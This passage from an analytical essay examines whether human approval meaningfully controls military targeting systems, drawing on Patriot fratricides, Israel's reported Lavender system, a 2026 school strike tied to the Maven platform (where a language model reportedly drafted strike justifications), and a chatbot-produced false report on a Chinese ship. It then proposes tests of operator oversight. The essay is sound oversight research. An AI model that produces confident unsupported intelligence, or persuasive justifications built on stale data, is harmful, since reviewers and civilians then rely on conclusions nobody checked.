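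The crew could have held their fire, and the Board thought that if they had, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But they had no good reason to wait. Their only check besides the software's classification was the radio query, and the Board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The query could not distinguish a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy missile, since neither would reply.

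Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes what happened. The launchers were on standby, which prevented them from firing. When the radar showed what looked like a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so it fired once they were ready.

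In this case, the launchers could not have fired until someone deliberately changed their status. But the order was to get ready, and apparently nobody decided to shoot. An inspector who checked only whether the weapon needed a human act before firing would have found that it did.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A crew that knew this would have had reason to doubt a warning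 even from very accurate software.

The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also criticised the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed poorly. Problems with identification continued after the war. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that when a US Navy cruiser shot down a friendly jet in 2024, investigators found faults in the cruiser's identification system that had gone largely unaddressed.

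### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the investigation on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

The officers said that the people who approved Lavender's targets often acted as a "rubber stamp". One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked someone. It had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. It then let officers treat the system's lists much like orders.

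These officers' position is very close to Brandt's. Unlike him, they knew roughly how often the system was wrong, but they had little to help them tell the wrong targets from the right ones. Checking a target's sex exposed a mistake when Lavender had marked a woman, because the army assumed that Hamas's armed wing had no women. It did not expose the mistake when the system had confused a man with someone of the same name, or had marked a man using a phone that once belonged to a militant. By the approval formula, such a check can lower the error rate only to the extent that the people wrongly marked are women.

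Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At Adler's ten minutes each, it would take nearly 6,200 hours, or about 26 days for 30 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A large army could have found 30 analysts, so the short reviews look like a choice about priorities. One officer also recalled superiors constantly pressing for more targets, which would have made refusing them harder.

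The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement the Guardian published the same day, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the reported system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's further restrictions.

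The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is. Both could be accurate about the checks, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would help settle the matter, but the army does not seem to have released any.

The reported error rate is also uncertain. Keating writes that Lavender made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time, but the figure comes from the army's own sample and depends on whom the army counted as a militant. A broader definition would make the same list look more accurate. Even if the rate is right, it applies to the people Lavender marked, and nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army attacked.

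### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described many small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

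The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), found that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016. The school also had its own website. The Washington Post's analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017.

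The main American target database still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the record.

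No public account names the person who approved the strike. Under American doctrine, commanders decide what to hit, after analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers have worked on the target. Much of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that draws on more than 150 data inputs. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, officials told Bloomberg that Maven reduced hours of work to minutes. The site went into Maven under its old classification, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

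The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen targets like the Minab site beforehand, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show how long reviews took. How long anyone spent reviewing that site is not public. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is harder to excuse than haste under attack, especially when a government starts the operation by choice.

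Some of the staff also **misunderstood what the software did**. Officials said people at US Central Command, which oversaw the attack, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to NDTV, Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. These staff lacked basic functional understanding, because nobody had set Maven up to check how old its data were.

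More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. If five people each have an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting an error, all five will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But if they all consult the same false record, they will probably all miss it. The reviewers needed a different source, and even an ordinary web search might have been enough.

NDTV reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, and no rule required them to. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

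### Whether AI was to blame

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed humans. Military Times summarises their explanation as stale data that people had curated and fed to Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought it was a strike on given coordinates, not an AI malfunction.

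Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had Maven. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers picked the wrong building. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

This account and Bloomberg's are mostly consistent. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and others may have checked less carefully because they expected software to catch errors. They might have missed the error even without that expectation, since time pressure and the loss of the specialists could explain the failure on their own.

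The role of language models is no clearer. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. No public evidence shows what, if anything, Claude wrote about Minab. If it drafted a justification from the database entry, the lawyer who reviewed it would have read a well-argued case for bombing a naval facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

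Critics also cite Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The figure is old and has little bearing on Minab, where the error apparently came from a database rather than a misread image.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission examined the strike on the school and a second strike on the same day. It said the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

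The Pentagon's report was nearly complete for months, but in October officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not seem to have released it by late November. Until it does, most of what outsiders know about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

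### What changed in Maven

Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system since the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises that report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

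The public information is probably the most useful of these changes, because it comes from outside the faulty database. Software that compared each target with online maps would have had a good chance of detecting a school with a website. But Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, so a person must fix any record it flags.

The changes also make the software do checks that some staff had wrongly assumed it already did. Because that assumption will now be more accurate, staff may search even less for errors that the software does not flag. Whether strikes become safer depends on whether the new checks catch more errors than staff stop catching.

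The changes do not reduce the number of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Arms Control Association) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in November that forces are using such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the systems largely did what people had programmed them to do, but that the humans may have been unable to keep up.

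### The cargo of a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public sources and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report.

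Commanders treated the report as ordinary intelligence. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship on a false charge would at least have caused a serious diplomatic dispute.

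Nobody has explained publicly why officials took the closer look. If a rule required it, the military had a working safeguard, but if someone was merely curious, the same error could go uncaught next time. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites CNN's sources as saying that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching them.

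The commanders had the authority to refuse and apparently enough time to check, but for most of the episode they did not know there was anything unusual to check, because the report looked like any other. Shanahan wants nuclear assessments to disclose the use of generative AI, and such disclosure would have helped here too.

The analyst was also a human in the loop and approved the chatbot's conclusion by sending it on. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers never asked where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. It is not known how carefully this analyst checked.

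The error did no lasting harm partly because the operation was slow and reversible. Like the Fail Safe bombers of 1958, the boarding teams could set out on a doubtful report and still turn back, whereas a missile strike on a school cannot be undone once someone finds the mistake.

The Pentagon and the analyst's command did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore depends on CNN's four anonymous sources. CNN could not determine what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own.

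### Ukrainian drones after lock-on

Ukraine uses AI both to find targets and to guide drones to them, and the operator's role differs between the two. Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. The platform does not fire weapons, and people validate the targets. At that rate, it would identify a target about every 50 seconds, day and night. Spending ten minutes on each would take 2,000 hours a week, or 50 people working full time. *Human vs. Machine* warns that exhausted staff may approve recommendations they cannot re-evaluate, but it gives no measured approval rates from Ukraine.

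Small attack drones mostly use autonomy at the end of the flight. The pilot flies by live video, finds a target and locks on to it, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. The main reason is jamming, which often cuts the radio link as the drone approaches. In a 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

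After lock-on, the operator's remaining choices depend on the drone and the link. If the video still works and the design allows it, he may be able to break off the attack or choose another target. If jamming has cut the link, he can do nothing. Even with a good link he has little time, because a drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour arrives in 18 seconds. Public accounts rarely cover how often operators abort after lock-on or how many drone models allow it.

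The decision that matters usually comes before lock-on. An operator who has watched a vehicle on video and recognised it as a tank understands the attack about as well as a pilot who fires an AMRAAM, and perhaps better, since the operator has seen the target. The danger is that, after lock-on, the software may lose the tank behind trees and pick up a car, or a civilian may walk into view.

Matviyuk's company Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to Military Times said they always leave the final strike decision to a person because the risk of harming civilians is too high. Their drones could still guide themselves to the target if the lock-on counts as the final decision. Matviyuk also said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage, which gives his customers a practical reason to keep a pilot.

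Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each attack. As with C-RAM, people on the ground could die while the system waited for approval, and the drones carry no passengers. Someone still has to make sure that the interceptor cannot misidentify a crewed aircraft as a drone, the way the Patriot's software misidentified two aircraft as missiles.

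### The cases against the four requirements

The table shows each case alongside the four things that can be missing when a human is present. The Lavender row is based on +972's sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes.

| Case | Knowledge of the system | Time | Power to refuse | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Knew it was new and might be faulty | About 5 minutes | Could report a false alarm | Optical images, and later ground radar |
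| Tornado, 2003 | Trained to trust it, with little practice on false alarms | About 1 minute | Could hold fire | A radio query, which failed |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Apparently did not expect "ready" to mean "fire" | None once the launchers were ready | Lost once the launchers were ready | None reported |
| Lavender | Knew the rough error rate, but not why it marked a person | About 20 seconds | Formally yes, under pressure for more targets | Little beyond the target's sex |
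| Minab, 2026 | Some staff expected it to flag old data | Compressed, exact length not public | Commanders could drop a target | Available, but not in the target database |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Commanders did not know that AI was involved | Enough for a second look | Could call off the boarding | Not public |
| Ukrainian drone after lock-on | Probably varies by unit | Seconds | Only with a working link and a suitable design | Live video, mostly before lock-on |

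In nearly every case, someone had the formal power to refuse, but that power did little by itself. The people who fired on the Tornado could have held fire, and the commanders in the Minab strike could have called it off, but neither group had a reason it could recognise for doing so. The time available doesn't explain which decisions were right either. Petrov judged correctly with five minutes to decide, while the planners who mistakenly chose the Minab site did so before the war began.

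Whether people had independent information matches the outcomes better. Petrov had some and used it. The Tornado crew's only check failed, and the evidence about the school never reached the people who needed it. The case of the Chinese ship may fit too, although nobody has said what the officials compared the report with. Knowledge of the system also mattered, because it gave Petrov reason to doubt the computer's warning.

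### What a few known cases can support

These cases are not a fair sample of human approvals. The public knows about Petrov because he and others talked after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about the ship because four people spoke to CNN. An operator who rejects a wrong target rarely makes the news, and a strike on the wrong house may not either if nobody investigates who lived there.

Five of the cases are single events. In two of them, Petrov's and the ship's, a person caught the error in time, and in the other three nobody did. These counts don't show how often people catch errors, because caught and uncaught errors may not be equally likely to become public. If the public heard about one in two uncaught errors but only one in 100 caught ones, the three known failures would imply 6 in total and the two known catches would imply 200, so people would be catching 97 per cent of errors. If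 those chances were reversed, there would be 300 failures and 4 catches, and people would be catching about 1 per cent.

Single cases can still refute general claims. The Tornado case shows that a trained crew with the power to refuse may fire on a friendly aircraft. Petrov's case shows that a human can stop a machine's error under great pressure, so approval is not always empty. A case can also reveal how a failure happens. Before Minab, few people outside the Pentagon would have guessed that an analyst's note about a school might sit for years in a system that the target database could not read.

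The recorded cases are much weaker evidence on whether AI makes war more or less dangerous for civilians, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, attempts such a comparison for American strikes in Somalia, where the military tried out early AI tools. It finds that civilian harm rose when AI came into targeting, and it finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The rise could have other causes, such as more frequent strikes or looser rules on when to attack. To separate these from the effect of the software, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon apparently had no such record for Iraq in 2024.

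## How operator understanding could be specified and tested

A government can promise that its operators understand their weapons without setting a passing score. The sample requirements that Boardman and McNeish reproduce leave blanks for such scores. A system must provide "[sufficient time]" and a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the situation, and each project replaces the bracketed words with something measurable. An official who wrote "twenty seconds" in the first bracket would have met the requirement for Brandt. The standard therefore depends on what officials put in the brackets and on who checks it.

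### Kwik's five elements

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, tried to settle what such a list should contain. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) compares what states, organisations and scholars demanded between 2013 and 2021 and sorts their demands into five elements.

| Element | What Kwik means by it | What it would ask of Adler |
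|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing the weapon, its surroundings and how the two interact | Know that the software confuses tractors with tanks at dusk, and that farmers here work until dark |
| Weaponeering | Choosing the means of attack, or deciding against this one | Tell someone who can act on it that the software is unfit for tonight's task |
| Context control | Limiting targets, area and time, and intervening where a link allows it | Keep within the limits, and refuse or stop an attack in time |
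| Predictability | Foreseeing the likely effects | Say what will probably happen if she approves |
| Accountability | Answering fairly for the result | Answer for what she knew and could have changed |

The last column adapts the framework because Kwik wrote it for the "deployer", the person, usually a commander, who decides to send the weapon. The framework mentions the operator only as someone who supervises the weapon over a data link, and Kwik found open disagreement about whether control requires such a link. But Brandt is the last person who could look at the target, so he does part of the deployer's job without knowing what the deployer knows.

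Kwik treats predictability and accountability as results of the other three elements. A commander who knows the weapon and the place can foresee the effects, and then cannot plead ignorance if something goes wrong. This works only if somebody checks what the commander or operator knows. A signed training form would take away Brandt's excuse without adding to his knowledge. Kwik leaves open how much awareness the law requires, so an inspector could use the framework to decide what to test, but not to set a passing score.

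### Five tests

A standard for operators could have five parts, each with a test that Brandt would fail. The numbers below are suggestions.

The operator should be able to predict where the system fails. An examiner shows Adler 40 scenes that did not appear in her training and asks, before the software runs, whether it will label each vehicle correctly. The examiner should choose the scenes so that the software fails in half of them. If it failed in only one in ten, someone who always answered "yes" would score 90 per cent. With an even split, a person who guesses gets 26 or more right only about 4 times in 100, so 26 is a sensible minimum. If Adler learned about dusk in training, the examiner should try fog, smoke and low winter sun, to see whether she understands why the software fails or has only memorised that it fails at dusk.

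She should also **state the evidence for and against a target**. The examiner gives her a file with several facts that support the software's label and several that count against it, such as a patrol's report of ploughing that morning. She earns marks only for the facts she finds, not for repeating the label. The examiner can also test her grasp of the consequences by asking what would happen if she refused or waited. In normal work, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document a reason whether they agree or disagree with a machine. Brandt's superiors ask for a reason only when she disagrees. Written reasons easily turn into a stock phrase, but an examiner can detect this by changing one decisive fact and presenting the case again a month later. If neither her decision nor her reason changes, the fact played no part in the decision.

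The third test is whether she **knows how sure to be**. For each target, Adler gives the probability that the software's label is right, and the examiner compares her probabilities with the truth. If she says 90 per cent for 50 targets, about 45 of the labels should be right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the result (1 if the label was right, 0 if it was wrong), so a lower score is better.

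Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are right. Brandt knows only this overall rate, so he says 90 per cent every time. He is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but he does not distinguish one target from another. Adler gives 97.5 per cent to 80 clear targets, of which 78 are right, and 60 per cent to 20 doubtful ones, of which 12 are right. She is also perfectly calibrated and scores just under 0.07. An examiner should therefore report both calibration and how well the probabilities separate right proposals from wrong ones.

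Confidence alone is a poor guide to understanding, even among people who have all the evidence in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers built small programs with a coding agent, which sometimes produced a defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 these defects. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 for the defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed.

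The operator should be able to **refuse without penalty**, and the record of actual refusals should show this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, says that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. If one proposal in ten is wrong and an operator catches half of the errors, he can be expected to refuse at least 5 per cent of proposals, and the chance that he approves 100 in a row is below 1 per cent. An inspector who finds such a run should ask why. She should also compare the later ratings and postings of operators who refused often with those of their colleagues. Refusals in an exercise are weaker evidence, because refusing does not mean losing a real target.

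Finally, the operator should be able to **obtain information that does not come from the same system**. The examiner corrupts one source in a simulation, for example by leaving an old military entry in the database for a building that is now a school, and checks whether the operator can discover the error in the time allowed. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, point out that a human reviewer and a second model may not be independent checks, because both may rely on the same incorrect reference material. An inspector therefore has to trace each item on the screen to its origin. Brandt would fail this test because of his equipment, and the failure should be recorded against whoever bought it.

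### Freezing the simulation

An operator may know the software well and still lose track of what is happening. The engineer Mica Endsley developed a test for this in the 1980s. Trainers stop a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens and question the operator. They might ask Adler how many vehicles are near the target, which could be civilian, and where the bus will be in two minutes. They then compare her answers with the simulator's record and resume the exercise.

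In a 1995 experiment on a navigation task, Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after an automated adviser failed. Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies concluded that the freeze method was sensitive and predicted performance. She invented the method, so an independent review would be stronger evidence, but the basic design is sound because people's answers can be checked against the simulator.

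The freeze is most useful for explaining a mistake. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer who has not followed the situation, one who defers to the machine, and one whose skill has decayed. Any of them might approve a strike on a tractor. If Adler cannot say what is near the target, she needs a better display or fewer screens to watch. If she describes a tractor and approves the strike anyway, she is deferring to the software. If she cannot tell a tractor from a tank with the software switched off, she needs practice.

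### Answering before the machine does

In some interfaces, people enter their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this a condition of competent review and proposes tracking how often reviewers record such a judgement and how often it differs from the machine's. This is harder in targeting, because showing an object on the screen already suggests that the software proposed it. Designers could hide the software's label and mix in some objects that it did not propose.

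The experiments on meal planning and on the random robot gave mixed evidence on whether this reduces errors. Participants in the meal-planning experiment liked the most effective designs least, so operators might look for ways around them. No published study seems to have tested such an interface with working targeting staff.

A more certain benefit is the record of the operator's judgements. Suppose Adler's first judgement differs from the software's on 30 of 300 targets, and she then accepts the software's judgement on 24 of them. If investigators later find that she was right the first time about 12 of the 24, her commander knows that she was wrong to change her mind in half of those cases, without anyone having planted an error. Brandt could not make a first judgement, because a coordinate gives him nothing to judge, and this would be clear as soon as the interface was installed.

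### Planting sixty errors

In a seeded-error test, an examiner mixes recommendations known to be wrong into an operator's work and counts how many she catches. Schwaninger and Wales, who study airport security, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for people watching radar screens.

Airports use the method every day. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs onto 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags, and a screener who presses the alarm learns at once whether the threat was fictional. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to carry past them. This result is encouraging but not conclusive,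 because an earlier study had found a modest link in one set of data and none in another.

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. When a low score could lead to someone losing their job, Buser and colleagues would ideally want a reliability above 0.9, which would take nearly 400 images per screener by the formula they use.

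Suppose a force wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that Adler misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors. If she missed 5 per cent, her chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 for 58 errors and 0.049 for 59, so she has to catch 59 out of 59.

A good operator who misses only 2 per cent of errors would usually fail this test, because she has about a 30 per cent chance of catching all 59. A longer test with 181 errors that allows up to four misses supports the same claim, and she would pass it about 70 per cent of the time.

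Now suppose Adler catches 54 of 60 errors. Her score is 90 per cent, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 79.5 to 96.2 per cent. She may miss about one error in five, or fewer than one in 25. A commander who reports "90 per cent" without the interval overstates how precisely the test measured her ability.

The catch rate also means little without the false-rejection rate, since an operator who refuses every proposal will catch all 60 incorrect ones. The examiner therefore needs to include correct proposals in the test as well, say 240.

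| Operator | Wrong proposals refused | Right proposals refused | *d′* | Wrong share of approvals, if 1 proposal in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 54 of 60 (90%) | 12 of 240 (5%) | 2.9 | 1.2% |
| Someone who refuses nine in ten at random | 54 of 60 (90%) | 216 of 240 (90%) | 0 | 10% |

The last column comes from the approval formula. The index *d′*, which Gan and Gan recommend, combines the two rates:

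*d′* = *z*(share of wrong proposals refused) − *z*(share of right proposals refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. An operator who cannot tell right proposals from wrong ones scores zero, however many the operator refuses.

The same index can be used to measure what the operator and the software add to each other. If their evidence is independent and the software gives a graded confidence score, the squares of their separate *d′* values add up to the square of their joint value. An operator who scores 2 alone, working with software that scores 1.5 alone, should reach 2.5, because 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. If she reaches only 2, the software is adding nothing. They may be relying on the same evidence, or she may be following the software where she should trust herself. *Keeping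 an Eye on AI* (2026) treats catching errors as an intermediate level of oversight and synergy between person and machine as the most demanding level. A joint score of 2.5 would be synergy.

Seeds test an operator only on the kinds of error the examiner plants. If all 60 are tractors at dusk, the result doesn't show that Adler would notice an ambulance. A force should take its seeds from mistakes it has made, including outdated database entries and confused names. It needs another 59 seeds for each additional kind of error it wants to make the same claim about.

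The share of errors matters too, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Adler will probably do better in a test where one proposal in five is wrong than on a night when only one in 100 is. A test with 59 errors would need 5,900 proposals at the rate of one in 100, which would take 983 hours at ten minutes each. At one in five, it would need 295 proposals and take about 49 hours. A force could test each operator at the higher rate and pool results from many operators to estimate performance at the realistic rate.

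A pass should also expire. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so lost skill is only one possible explanation. American reactor operators keep their licences active by working at least seven eight-hour shifts (or five of twelve hours) every quarter, and take an operating test every year. Targeting staff could have similar requirements, with a new test whenever an update changes the errors the software makes.

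### What approval rates and review times reveal

Console logs are much cheaper than any of these tests. They can prove that a review was inadequate, but not that it was good. If Brandt approves all 1,000 proposals and one in ten is wrong, he has approved about 100 wrong strikes. An approval rate of 90 per cent would look right, but he could reach it by refusing every tenth target without assessing any of them.

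Review times have the same weakness. If the drone video lasts 40 seconds, an operator who approved after 20 did not watch it all. One who took ten minutes may have watched it, or may have been doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time went to repairing the defect rather than finding it. The successful programmers also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure, so a force cannot expect such sensors to show whether an operator reviewed the evidence carefully.

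The pattern of times is more informative than the average. Adler should take longer over a blurred shape at dusk than over a clear one at noon. If her times are the same for both, either she does not know about the problem or she has no time to act on it.

### How the tests can mislead

Operators learn to recognise tests. Screeners at one international airport thought about a third of the projected test images looked unrealistic. A crew that spots the fakes will score well and still miss real errors. Examiners can make tests harder to recognise by using recordings of real mistakes and replacing them often. They can also ask operators afterwards which cases they believed were planted.

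A test can also make people more alert for a short time. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Still, if a force announces a test and runs it in one morning, the results may reflect alertness that doesn't last.

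Exercises do not reproduce combat stress. Trainers can deprive a crew of sleep, interrupt it by radio and have a superior demand more targets, but nobody will be afraid of dying or of killing a family. Airports check screeners' scores on projected images against covert tests with real objects. The military equivalent would be to have investigators visit strike sites and check whether crews with high exercise scores approved fewer wrong targets.

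These tests belong in simulators that copy the console and replay old missions. Planting targets in live operations would give more realistic results, but it is too dangerous. A screener who misses a fictional gun does no harm because the bag contains no gun, but if an operator misses a planted target, a real order to strike a real place may go forward, and someone's life then depends on a second mechanism removing the plant in time. Operators might also start to dismiss genuine oddities as tests.

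### Secret results and rival states

A force that tests its own operators has reasons to make the test easy. GAO audits the American government for Congress, and its *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016) describes how self-testing went wrong at the TSA, which screens passengers at American airports. In 2015 the TSA found that one of its two programmes of covert tests had produced unreliable results, with pass rates probably higher than screeners' real performance. It hired a contractor to run independent tests. In every year from 2009 to 2014, airports also failed to report complete data on the projected images.

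Outsiders could not have discovered this from the scores, because the covert test results are classified as secret. Scores for targeting crews would be at least as sensitive, since an enemy who learned that crews fail at dusk would move its forces then. A government could publish the method, the number of operators tested and the share who passed, and show the details to legislators and auditors with security clearances. The examiners should not report to the commander whose crews they examine.

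Verification between states is much harder, for the reason Lin gave about limits on AI in nuclear command. Ten minutes can be changed to twenty seconds with just a setting on a console. A state could invite foreign observers to a test, choose its best crew, and change the setting after the observers left. It would also be reluctant to show a rival the software or the kinds of errors its crews miss. Allies who operate the same system could learn more from joint exercises.

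States could promise to keep sealed logs of review times, refusals and sources, and to open them to investigators after a disputed strike. A government could still falsify the logs or refuse to open them, though a refusal would be visible. Even without verification, an agreed test would give states a shared meaning for the Geneva phrase that a weapon's effects "can be understood". A force that wants to avoid shooting down its own aircraft also has reason to run the test whatever its rivals do.

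### When nobody can pass

Some systems will be impossible for any operator to control properly because the decision is too fast, the link fails or nobody can tell when the software goes wrong. Control then has to come from limits on targets, area and duration. Kwik accepts that if a commander struggles to understand a weapon, much tighter control over where and how it operates can compensate.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, suggest writing such exchanges as "if-then" rules. The "if" describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task, and the "then" sets the human control the law would require for each use. Test results could be used in such rules, as in these invented examples.

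| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The crew passes at noon over farmland | Its operators may approve targets there, with ten minutes for each |
| The same crew fails at dusk | No approvals over farmland at dusk without a second source, such as a patrol |
| Nobody will see the target before the strike | Only tanks and similar objects, in an area that people have checked for civilians, for no longer than that check stays valid |
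| A system must intercept rockets within seconds | The officer who switches it on takes the test, and civilian aircraft stay out of range |
| No operator passes and no limit keeps civilians out | The force does not use the system |

Limits still require some understanding, because somebody has to choose them. But checking that a stretch of sea is empty is far easier than checking how a neural network behaves. Limits, including the restrictions that Wood proposes, help much less in a city.

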